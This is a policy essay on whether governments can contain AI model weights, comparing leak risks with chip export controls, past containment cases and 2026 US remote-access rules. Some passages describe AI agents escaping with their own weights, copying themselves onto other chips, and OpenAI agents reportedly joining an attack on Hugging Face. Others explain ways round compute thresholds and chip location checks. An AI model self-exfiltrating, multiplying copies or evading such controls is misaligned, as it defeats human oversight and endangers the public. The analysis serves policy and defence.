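If one organisation leaks a model's weights, whoever receives the file can pass on copies, so a single leak can eventually supply everyone. Smugglers who divert 5% of a country's chips get only those chips. A chip control that works 95% of the time therefore keeps most chips where the government wants them, while a control on weights that holds at 49 of 50 organisations may achieve very little.

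Better security helps, but the improvement has to be large. To have a 90% chance of no leak in three years, each of 50 holders would need a yearly risk of about 0.07%, nearly thirty times lower than 2%. Cutting the number of holders from 50 to 5 would reduce the risk less, but a developer can decide to do it right away.

The model is crude, and its weakest assumption is probably that holders leak independently. Many organisations run the same software, so one flaw could expose several of them together. If leaks come in clusters, the chance of no leak is higher than the table shows. In the extreme case, where all 50 holders leak together or not at all, that chance is 94%, the same as for one holder.

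Holders also differ in how careful they are, and thieves will look for the careless ones. If one organisation has a 20% yearly risk of a leak, the chance of no leak over three years is at most about 51%. The 2% figure is only an illustration. Nobody can measure the true rate well, because unnoticed thefts don't get into the statistics.

A leak doesn't always reach everyone. An activist who steals weights may publish them, but an intelligence service has good reason to keep them to itself. If a rival state has the model but the public does not, that matters to a government worried about terrorists, but it is little comfort to one worried mainly about that rival.

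The comparison is too optimistic about chips in one way. Diverting 5% of the chips yields only 5% of the computing power, but that can be enough for a dangerous project. Five per cent of a million chips is 50,000, which could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 23 days at the chip speed assumed earlier and with no time wasted. The chips would have to be in one place or closely connected, which smuggled chips often may not be. A government judging a chip control therefore has to consider how many chips end up together as well as the percentage that gets through.

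### Secrets, skill and ageing models

Organisations do keep some valuable secrets for years, which is consistent with the risk model. A single holder with a 2% yearly risk has about an 82% chance of keeping its file safe for a decade. But a company that sells access to an AI model has to put the weights on many machines, often ones owned by another company. The record also somewhat overstates how well secrets are kept, because an owner whose file has been quietly copied still believes it is secret.

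Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, despite its strict security. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that even if an AI project had security like that at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, its key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. This evidence concerns ideas, which many scientists carried in their heads. A file of model weights is easier to lock up, but a thief who gets it has the whole model at once.

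Another objection is that know-how is partly tacit, meaning people learn it by practice and can't fully write it down. Sastry and colleagues cite studies finding that information about bomb design is often not enough to build a bomb. A country with the drawings still needs the material and experienced engineers. Much of the skill in training a large model is probably tacit too.

Weights, however, are the result of that skill, and someone can use them without having it. Sastry and colleagues judge that a person with moderate expertise in machine learning could run published weights and skip the huge cost of training. They see no obvious parallel in nuclear proliferation. The objection is stronger for what people do once they have the weights. A thief may still be unable to train a better model, and someone who asks the model how to grow a dangerous virus will still need some laboratory skill.

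Models also date quickly, so a leak after three years may not matter much. The risks in the table are lower over a single year, but with 50 holders a leak is still more likely than not. An old model also loses its commercial value faster than its capacity for harm. Defenders may have fixed most of the software flaws a model can find by the time it leaks, but a model that can help someone make a pathogen will still be able to do so when better models exist.

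Rivals would eventually catch up even without a leak. Sastry and colleagues expect better algorithms and hardware to bring any given ability within reach of smaller developers, so controls mostly affect when others get it. On that view, a leak loses the developer whatever remains of its lead. If competitors need 18 months to match a model and it leaks after 6, the developer loses 12 months. That loss may be large if governments were using the time to prepare vaccines or repair software, and small otherwise.

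A file is useless without hardware, so controlling chips can limit how many copies people run. But a single copy needs so little computing power that the machine running it is very hard to find.

### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons often mean only that it is as dangerous. Ivo Daalder argues in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that governments should control AI as they control nuclear technology. He reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has likened the most powerful systems to nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. If they are right about the danger, the case for strict control is strong, but the methods used on plutonium might still not work on AI.

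Scholars who defend those methods mostly have chips in mind. *Chips for Peace*, a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe that Hatz describes, would have participating states regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits and restrict the supply of chips to states that stay out. Mauricio Baker studied how well countries had verified nuclear arms agreements and argued that AI treaties could be verified about as well as the successful nuclear agreements, if they concentrate on hardware and if engineers develop the inspection methods in advance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the NPT and the treaty banning chemical weapons as the best precedents for binding rules with inspections. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues go beyond chips and include the security of model weights in a nonproliferation strategy.

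Critics of the nuclear analogy tend to have models and knowledge in mind. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that people can copy technical knowledge without limit, while nuclear technology depends on finite raw materials, and that companies profit from spreading their models widely. It adds that AI's strategic value rises continuously, with no point at which a state "has" AI as it would have a bomb, so inspectors would lack an obvious threshold to guard. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that the differences outweigh the similarities, partly because tens of companies and countries develop AI. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to releasing a powerful general capability to the public.

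Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point out in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that hundreds of millions of people depend on commercial AI models, so a government can't shut one away like enriched uranium without consequences. Users who lose access look for a substitute, and the easiest one to find may be a foreign model with open weights. This is a good argument against suddenly withdrawing a widely used model, but a weaker one against guarding the weights of a model that customers can still use over the internet.

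Both sides regard published weights as a threat to any system built on the comparison between chips and uranium, including Sastry and colleagues, who defend the comparison. They disagree mainly about how much a government gains by controlling chips, which it can count. Baker thinks hardware may give inspectors enough to work with. AI Frontiers doubts that high-end chips will remain a constraint, since better algorithms can do more with less computing power.

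An essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which Minval Politika carried in Russian, also warns that the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons assumes nuclear controls succeeded in ways that experts still dispute. North Korea built its weapons partly through illegal trading networks. Hatz replies to the critics that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it can show which nuclear policies won't transfer to AI. Panda (2026) makes a similarly limited case in *Trust, but P(verify)*. He thinks people trying to verify limits on AI can learn from the long and difficult history of nuclear verification, including the tedious work on definitions. He also thinks they should prepare the technical side before politicians are ready for an agreement.

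Timing matters more for controlling model weights than it did for uranium. Governments built much of the nuclear control system in response to crises, decades after the first bombs. They could start late because the material was still in physical places where inspectors could begin to count it. Once a model's weights have spread, new rules can restrain the people who obey them but can't recover the copies.

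## What happened when governments tried to contain other copyable things?

Governments were trying to restrict copyable information long before they worried about AI. In four American cases, the government tried to contain encryption software, a stolen hacking tool, printable gun files and the design of the hydrogen bomb. In a fifth case, the 2023 leak of a Meta model, a company rather than a government lost control, but it was the first large case involving AI weights. The information got out in all five cases, though what people could do with it varied considerably.

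### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it, because American spies wanted to keep reading foreign communications. Companies could fairly easily get permission to sell software abroad with keys of up to 40 bits. There are about 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) 40-bit keys, and a machine that tries a billion a second can try them all in 18 minutes. The same machine would need about 10²² years to try all the 128-bit keys, which Americans could use within the United States.

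In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, gave away a strong encryption program called PGP (Pretty Good Privacy). Other people put it on the internet, and copies reached other countries almost at once. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years, then dropped the case without charging him. US export rules covered source code on a floppy disk but generally not the same code on paper, as the Ninth Circuit noted in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). Zimmermann's company printed the source code of a later version in a set of books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

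The government loosened its controls in two steps. In late 1996 President Clinton moved the licensing of nonmilitary encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to build in a way to recover the keys. In January 2000 the government let companies sell retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review, and let programmers publish source code if they notified officials.

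The controls did hold back ordinary commercial products. For much of the 1990s, Netscape shipped a version of its browser with weak encryption to foreign users, most of whom never installed PGP. The weak encryption outlasted the policy, and researchers showed in 2015 that attackers could still trick many web servers into using the old export-strength keys.

### EternalBlue

The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, had a tool called EternalBlue that broke into computers through a flaw in Windows. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the agency had used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

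A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April 2017. Nobody has publicly established how the group got it. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment, began spreading through EternalBlue 28 days after the leak. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the hospital and health trusts in England. NotPetya followed on 27 June, 74 days after the leak, using EternalBlue and other methods. The White House put its damage at about $10 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya.

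The NSA couldn't get EternalBlue back once the file was public. Microsoft's patch limited the damage because EternalBlue didn't work against patched computers.

### Printable gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, began publishing files for 3D-printed guns and gun parts in 2012. Its best-known design, from 2013, is the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In May 2013 the State Department told the company to take its files down, under the same arms-export rules that had covered encryption. By then, people had downloaded the Liberator files about 100,000 times in two days, and file-sharing sites had copies.

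Defense Distributed sued, and in 2018 the federal government settled and agreed to let it publish the files. They went back online for a few days that July, until a court order and a letter from New Jersey's attorney general stopped them. The company then mailed the files to customers on USB drives, according to the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). In November 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in the state who isn't a licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed resumed online distribution in 2020 but screens its customers and excludes unlicensed people in New Jersey. The company claims "millions of downloads" in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026).

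New Jersey therefore changed how one company behaves, which is different from containing files that other people already had. The company stresses that printing a gun also takes a machine, materials and some judgement, but anyone can buy a printer and plastic. It also publishes files for the receiver of the AR-15 rifle, the part that federal law treats as the gun. Buyers can generally get the other parts without a background check, so a printed receiver replaces the one part that officials were monitoring.

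### The hydrogen bomb

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, even when a private citizen works it out. In February 1979 the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article for the political magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine sent it to the Department of Energy to check the facts, and the government went to court to stop publication.

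Judge Robert Warren blocked the article in March 1979 in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. He thought the article could save a medium-sized country from wasting time on approaches that wouldn't work, though he didn't consider it a do-it-yourself guide. One of his examples was a mistake by French physicists in the 1930s, who left a seemingly elementary step out of their equation for a chain reaction. Nobody noticed for about a year. He also acknowledged that clever people can work out a good deal without secret papers, as the physicist G. I. Taylor did when he calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

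The defendants then discovered that the government had mistakenly declassified two secret reports. One contained all three ideas the government considered essential, and both had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. In June the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin kept the ban anyway. Warren said he could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had read the reports.

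Other newspapers published the information that September, and the government dropped its lawsuit. *The Progressive* ran the article in November, according to the Free Speech Center's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The ban had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. By suing, the government had probably also told readers which ideas were worth looking for.

The weapons themselves spread far more slowly. Warren wrote that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", because it takes a large, sophisticated industry and a group of talented scientists. Five countries had hydrogen bombs in 1979. India and North Korea have since claimed to have tested one, though many experts doubt India's claim. A general account of the design has been in encyclopedias for decades, but a country still needs the nuclear material.

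### Meta's LLaMA

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It published the method but gave the weights only to researchers who applied and agreed to noncommercial terms.

A week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Another person then proposed adding the link to Meta's code page, supposedly to save the company bandwidth. At 16 bits per parameter, the largest model is about 130 gigabytes, which takes roughly three hours to download at 100 megabits per second.

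The models also turned out to need only modest hardware. Within another week, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released software that ran the smallest one on a laptop. That model takes up only 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Stanford researchers soon trained the same model to follow instructions for less than $600.

Meta asked websites to remove copies of LLaMA, and two US senators wrote to the company in June to complain about the leak. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for anyone who accepted its licence. The leak did little obvious harm, since LLaMA was weaker than the chatbots already on sale. Most recipients still couldn't train a comparable model from scratch, because Meta had used 2,048 specialised chips for about three weeks to train the largest LLaMA model.

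### Is publishing code protected speech?

Three of these disputes were about whether the US government may stop people from publishing information that others could use to do harm. The First Amendment to the Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American judges are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", an order or licensing rule that blocks speech in advance.

Warren accepted a prior restraint on the hydrogen-bomb article because he expected publication to cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. He reasoned that a mistaken ban could be reversed later, but a nuclear war could not. He also had a specific statute to apply. The government dropped the case before any higher court ruled on his decision.

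The main encryption case began when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, a program whose source code filled fewer than four pages. The State Department said he needed a licence for the code, for a set of instructions in English and even for his academic paper, although it later changed its mind about the paper. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no deadline once an application had gone to the President, and allowed no appeal to a court. The dissenting judge saw the code as a tool, because most people who want encryption code want to use it rather than discuss it.

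The judges in this case said that much software is surely not expressive, and they expressed no view on object code, the machine-readable form that a computer runs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, summarises the decision more broadly, as a ruling that source code is protected speech. The opinion isn't binding, since the Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case. The rehearing never took place because the dispute had become moot.

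Two other appeals courts later treated code as speech but left room for governments to restrict it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit said that the First Amendment protects source code, and that a judge should consider what the code does only when deciding whether the regulation is justified. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban was aimed at what the program did.

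In February 2026 the Third Circuit took a narrower view of the gun files. It held that the First Amendment doesn't cover purely functional code, and gave computer viruses and ransomware as examples of code that governments can ban. The court said judges should consider the code's technical form and purpose, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what, if anything, the code communicates. Defense Distributed lost because its complaint didn't include enough of these facts.

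Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) nevertheless considers the ruling somewhat helpful to technology companies because it confirms that code can be speech. Defense Distributed argues that the ruling conflicts with *Junger* and has asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter. The Court has told New Jersey to respond but may still decline to hear the case (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*).

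Model weights would probably be harder to defend as speech than Snuffle was, because people don't write the numbers by hand and can't read them like source code. A developer could still argue that it publishes weights so that other researchers can study them. Court cases also take much longer than copying, since LLaMA's weights leaked within a week of their release and New Jersey's dispute with Defense Distributed is in its ninth year.

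### Secrets that lasted

Some copyable secrets stay secret for years. A RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart used data from 2002 to 2016 on more than 200 "zero-day" vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's maker doesn't know about. Of these, 40% were still unknown to the public, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017). The flaws stayed undetected for 6.9 years on average. About a quarter lasted a decade or more, and another quarter lasted less than 18 months, The Intercept (2017) reported.

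These figures are close to what a constant risk would produce. With an average life of 6.9 years, about 13.5% of the surviving secrets would fail each year:

1 − e^(−1/6.9) ≈ 0.135

About 23% would then last a decade, and 20% would fail within 18 months. The researchers also found no pattern to which flaws stayed secret. Severe ones didn't come to light any sooner than minor ones.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* explains that the data came from a private research group that sold such tools, and the NSA may do better or worse. Ablon (2017) cautions in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* that the results apply only to similar collections. The results also don't measure how often zero-days leak, because a zero-day can stop being secret when a stranger finds the same flaw in their own copy of the program or when an update happens to remove it. Nobody can find a company's weights by examining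 their own computer, so well-guarded weights might last longer than a zero-day, at least until a rival trains something as good.

The United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb in 1952. Warren found in 1979, about 27 years later, that one of the bomb's three essential ideas had still never appeared in public literature, despite the reports on the open shelves.

### The common pattern

| Case | Who held the information | What a user also needed | How long control lasted |
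|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Many programmers and mathematicians | An ordinary computer | Hardly at all for PGP; most of the 1990s for commercial products |
| EternalBlue | The NSA, as far as anyone knew | A computer, and targets without the repair | More than five years, then not at all |
| Gun files | A company that wanted to publish them | A 3D printer, plastic and ammunition | A few days at most |
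| Hydrogen bomb | A few governments' weapons programmes | Nuclear material and a large industry | About 27 years for the full design; still largely in place for the weapon |
| LLaMA | Meta and the researchers it approved | A laptop for the smallest model | About a week |

Control lasted where few people held the information, or where using it required something physical and scarce. It failed quickly where neither was true. The need for a printer doesn't contain printed guns, for example, because printers are easy to buy. Scarce materials also seem to give stronger protection than a small group of holders does, since the NSA's secrecy ended in a day, but publishing Morland's article didn't give anyone plutonium.

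Five cases can't establish this as a general rule. They are famous mostly because the information got out, so the list leaves out secrets that never leaked. All five are American. Knowing the outcome also makes it easier to judge which materials were scarce. The hydrogen bomb is the only one of the five with a scarce physical requirement, and treaties, inspections and the fear of war also helped to contain it. Encryption had much stronger commercial support than the hydrogen bomb did.

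The evidence is stronger that a published file is hard to recall. No government or company got the published copies back in any of the five cases, and other leaked weights would be no easier to recover. Whether AI is more like the printed gun or the hydrogen bomb then depends on how scarce the chips are. Meta needed 2,048 chips to train its largest LLaMA model, but anyone with a laptop could run the smallest.

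## How can control of chips limit software that can be copied?

Copied weights need hardware to run, and the most capable models need many data-centre chips. A government that can't stop people from copying a model may therefore still be able to limit what they do with the copies.

Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing AI through compute on four properties of chips and their supply chain. Large groups of chips can be detected, their owners can keep others from using them, officials can measure their computing power, and a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nobody can quickly expand or replace those companies' work.

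### From lithography to the data centre

An AI chip passes through several companies before anyone uses it. TSMC uses ASML's lithography machines to make processors that other companies, chiefly Nvidia, design. A packaging company joins each processor to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Manufacturers build the finished chips into servers, often eight to a server, and data-centre companies wire the servers together. Customers can buy servers or rent time on them over the internet.

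Controls at the two ends of this chain work at different speeds. A country that can't buy lithography machines may be unable to make advanced chips for years, but it can keep using the chips it already has. A data-centre company can cut off a customer within seconds, but the customer may find another data centre.

The United States has added controls at almost every step. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the first set on 7 October 2022. These covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them and equipment for making chips. BIS updated them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explained in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. These rules also apply to many chips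 from Taiwan, because the "foreign direct product rule" extends American export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology.

A Chinese company could also design its own chip and have a foreign factory make it. In January 2025 BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which set out extra checks for chip factories and packaging companies. These businesses must presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and therefore need a licence, unless the businesses can show otherwise.

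That same month BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. In January 2026 it set terms for licensed sales of some chips to China. The January rule, published in the Federal Register, capped shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what American customers received and required buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users.

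Until late 2026, renting computing power was the main legal way for Chinese companies to get around US chip export rules. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the October 2023 rule restricted exports of chips to any country "for an entity" based in China, but left unclear whether this covered chips that a Chinese company only rented. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

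### Training, running and multiplying

Limits on compute can affect who trains a model, who runs one and how many copies run at once. Training a model, running one copy and running many copies take very different amounts of hardware.

Training takes the most compute. Thousands of chips each process part of the data and constantly exchange results, so they need fast connections and usually sit in one place. A country without a large cluster will find it hard to train a leading model, even if it has the same number of chips spread across many buildings.

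Running one copy takes much less. The 2-trillion-parameter model used as an example earlier fills 2 terabytes at 8 bits per parameter. Allow half as much again for working memory, mostly to keep track of the conversations in progress, and a copy needs 3 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so:

3,000 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes per chip = 37.5, or 38 chips

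Five ordinary eight-chip servers would be enough to run the model. Many universities and medium-sized companies could afford them, and so could a criminal group with a good income. Chip controls are therefore a poor way to stop a determined holder of stolen weights from running the model at all.

Chip controls can do more to limit how many copies run at once. Each running copy occupies chips that no other copy can use at the same time, so running a thousand copies takes about 38,000 H100s, more than are needed to train a very large model in 100 days.

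This limit matters most for agents. Someone who uses a model as a tool may need only one answer, such as a method for making a poison, and extra copies would add little. But a thousand agents can attack many more targets than one can, or try many more ways into the same target. An agent that escaped with its own weights would have to buy, rent or steal chips to run more copies, and the owner of stolen chips may notice the higher electricity bill and shut them down.

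A loaded copy can also serve many conversations at once, so there are more agents than copies. For each token (a word or part of a word), a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about 4 × 10¹² operations in this example. Some designs use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the same chips can run more agents, up to the limit of the chips' memory.

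### The 2026 rule on remote access

BIS measures a chip with a figure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The 2 is there because that counts as two operations. The bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies. An H100 can perform about 494.75 trillion of these operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is:

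2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

The chip works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same. Multiplying by bit length therefore keeps a chip from looking more powerful just because its maker quotes its speed on shorter numbers. BIS adds up the TPPs of a group of chips to get their "aggregate TPP."

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended BIS's controls to data centres that rent out their chips. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the official term.

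Under the rule, a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain customers access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. These customers are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides applications case by case.

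The rule also applies if a data centre starts to provide that much computing power to a Chinese company after its chips arrive. BIS treats the change as a new transfer, which needs its own licence. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one.

Sellers must collect the data centre's checks on its renters, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt first. These checks matter because the chip itself doesn't show who is renting it, and a Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary in Singapore.

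The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks the risk of diversion is higher than normal. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need a licence if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, also describes a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. In the document containing this rule, BIS also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

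Some gaps remain. The National Law Review points out that the text doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there haven't been exported. BIS also exempts computing power that a data centre provides only for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos. The exemption spares ordinary online shops, but the same chips can run a language model, so someone has to check how the customer uses them.

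It is also uncertain whether BIS has the authority for all of this. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over remote access. The bill passed the House of Representatives but hasn't become law.

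BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered rentals in which a listed company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It told companies that had broken the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements significant but contestable, so a court may have to decide.

### What fits under the threshold

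Each H100 counts for 15,832 towards the threshold of 12,000,000, so a data centre could rent up to 757 of them to Chinese companies without passing it. It would take fewer of Nvidia's newer chips to exceed the threshold. The National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s or 223 B300s would be enough.

The formula also gives the speed of the whole group at 16 bits:

12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷, operations per second

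The share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice is called utilisation, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a well-run training project. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take:

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 7.5 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 10.6 years

Training with 8-bit numbers, which some developers do for much of the work, would cut this to a little over five years. By then the model would be badly out of date.

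The same chips could start running a finished model today. Together they have about 60 terabytes of memory, enough for 20 copies of the 2-trillion-parameter model at 3 terabytes each.

| Task | H100s needed | What 757 H100s can do |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP | About 29,000 for 100 days | Finish in about 10.6 years |
| Run one copy of a 2-trillion-parameter model | 38 | Run it on about a twentieth of the chips |
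| Run 1,000 copies at once | About 38,000 | Run about 20 |

With those 20 copies, the group could run 750 agents around the clock, about as many as the OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. This assumes that the chips reach 10% of their 8-bit peak, or 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, since chips usually achieve lower utilisation when generating text than when training. At 4 × 10¹² operations per token, they would generate 37,500 tokens per second. Each agent would then produce 50 tokens per second, which is faster than anyone reads.

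The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low, but a limit that blocks a large training run may not block the use of a model that already exists. A Chinese company with a strong model, whether its own or someone else's, could stay under the threshold and still run hundreds of agents.

BIS wrote that the rule would keep data centres from supplying enough computing power for "training or running" advanced models. The threshold is much lower than it needs to be to prevent training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, since finishing one in 100 days would take nearly forty times as much computing power. The low threshold makes more sense for smaller projects. In 90 days, 757 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twenty times what AlphaFold 2 took, and fine-tuning an existing model often takes far less than that. The withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule was looser, since it let each customer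 receive chips totalling 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence.

TPP also leaves out memory, which often limits how many copies fit. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. A data centre could rent out 757 H200s under the same threshold, enough to hold about 35 copies. If the main worry is the number of running agents, a threshold that counted memory as well as speed would work better.

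Copies of a model are also easier to spread across data centres than a training run, because they don't need to exchange much data with each other. A company could rent from ten data centres, stay under the threshold at each and run about 200 copies in all. BIS has partly anticipated this by adding together the computing power of "linked data centers", which share work over a network as one system. It also reads the 2023 rule as covering any data centre where a listed company is the main remote user. A company that was a minor customer of ten unrelated data centres might still avoid both tests, and it is unclear whether BIS would count those data centres as linked if the customer's own software coordinated the agents.

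Such a customer would also be hard to spot from outside. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or perhaps twice that including its share of the server and cooling, so 757 of them need about 1 megawatt. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, and the largest data centres draw more than 100. Sastry and colleagues are right that large projects are detectable, but a small cluster that runs finished models mostly isn't, so the rule has to rely on sellers and data centres to keep honest records.

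### Controls on the chip itself

Licences apply when a company sells or rents out a chip. Some engineers and lawmakers also want to use the chip itself to help enforce the rules afterwards. The simplest proposal is to require it to prove its location.

One method of checking a chip's location relies on the speed of light. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside each chip. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key and sends back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the round trip took. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal is faster, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shanghai takes at least about 25 milliseconds.

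The test can confirm that a chip is roughly where it should be, but it can't show where a missing chip has gone. A slow reply may mean only that the network was busy, and a chip that its owner keeps offline doesn't reply at all. Someone who managed to extract the key could put it in another device in Singapore and use that device to reply. The government would still need inspectors to follow up when a chip fails the test.

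Location checks also don't stop people from renting chips remotely. A chip in Malaysia can pass every location check while a customer in Shenzhen uses it over the internet, so the government also needs to check who the customers are.

Sastry and colleagues list several mechanisms that would control what chips do. One is a physical limit on how many chips can exchange data at high speed. This would make large training runs very slow, but a group of 38 chips could still run a copy of the example model unless the limit was extremely low. Another mechanism would require several parties to approve a risky training run before the chips would carry it out, as some weapons require two people to turn keys.

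They also describe remote enforcement through the hardware. A chip might, for example, need a new digital permit every few weeks and slow down or stop without one. This could limit both training and running models. If an agent had copied itself to other chips, the authorities could let those chips' permits expire. But they would first have to identify the chips, and the agent could do a lot of damage in the weeks before the permits ran out. The permit system would also be a tempting target, because whoever stole its signing key might be able to switch off a large share of the world's AI chips.

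The paper describes these as illustrations. Its authors disagree about which, if any, would be desirable, and they caution that some need fundamental research first. Location checks are probably the closest to being ready for use, because they need only a secure key, some software and a network of servers.

Nvidia long resisted tighter export controls. An industry group it belongs to had argued that tracking chips was untested and might be technically infeasible, according to the Bloomberg reporter Maggie Eastland. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for government audits.

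The announcement weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, but it doesn't show that tracking works against a customer who tries to defeat it. A neocloud that wants to keep buying from Nvidia has a reason to leave the software running, while a smuggler will try to remove it or disconnect the machine. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia also signalled it was open to limits on exports to US adversaries. In July, the company had warned that a proposal to restrict remote access could materially affect its business.

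### The bills in Congress

Three bills would put more of this into law. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to add them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets US military policy, and that Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains. The bills gained support in November, after news reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a suspected Chinese agent. Lawmakers told The Straits Times that the allegations made new limits on China's access to chips more likely (*Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access*, 2026).

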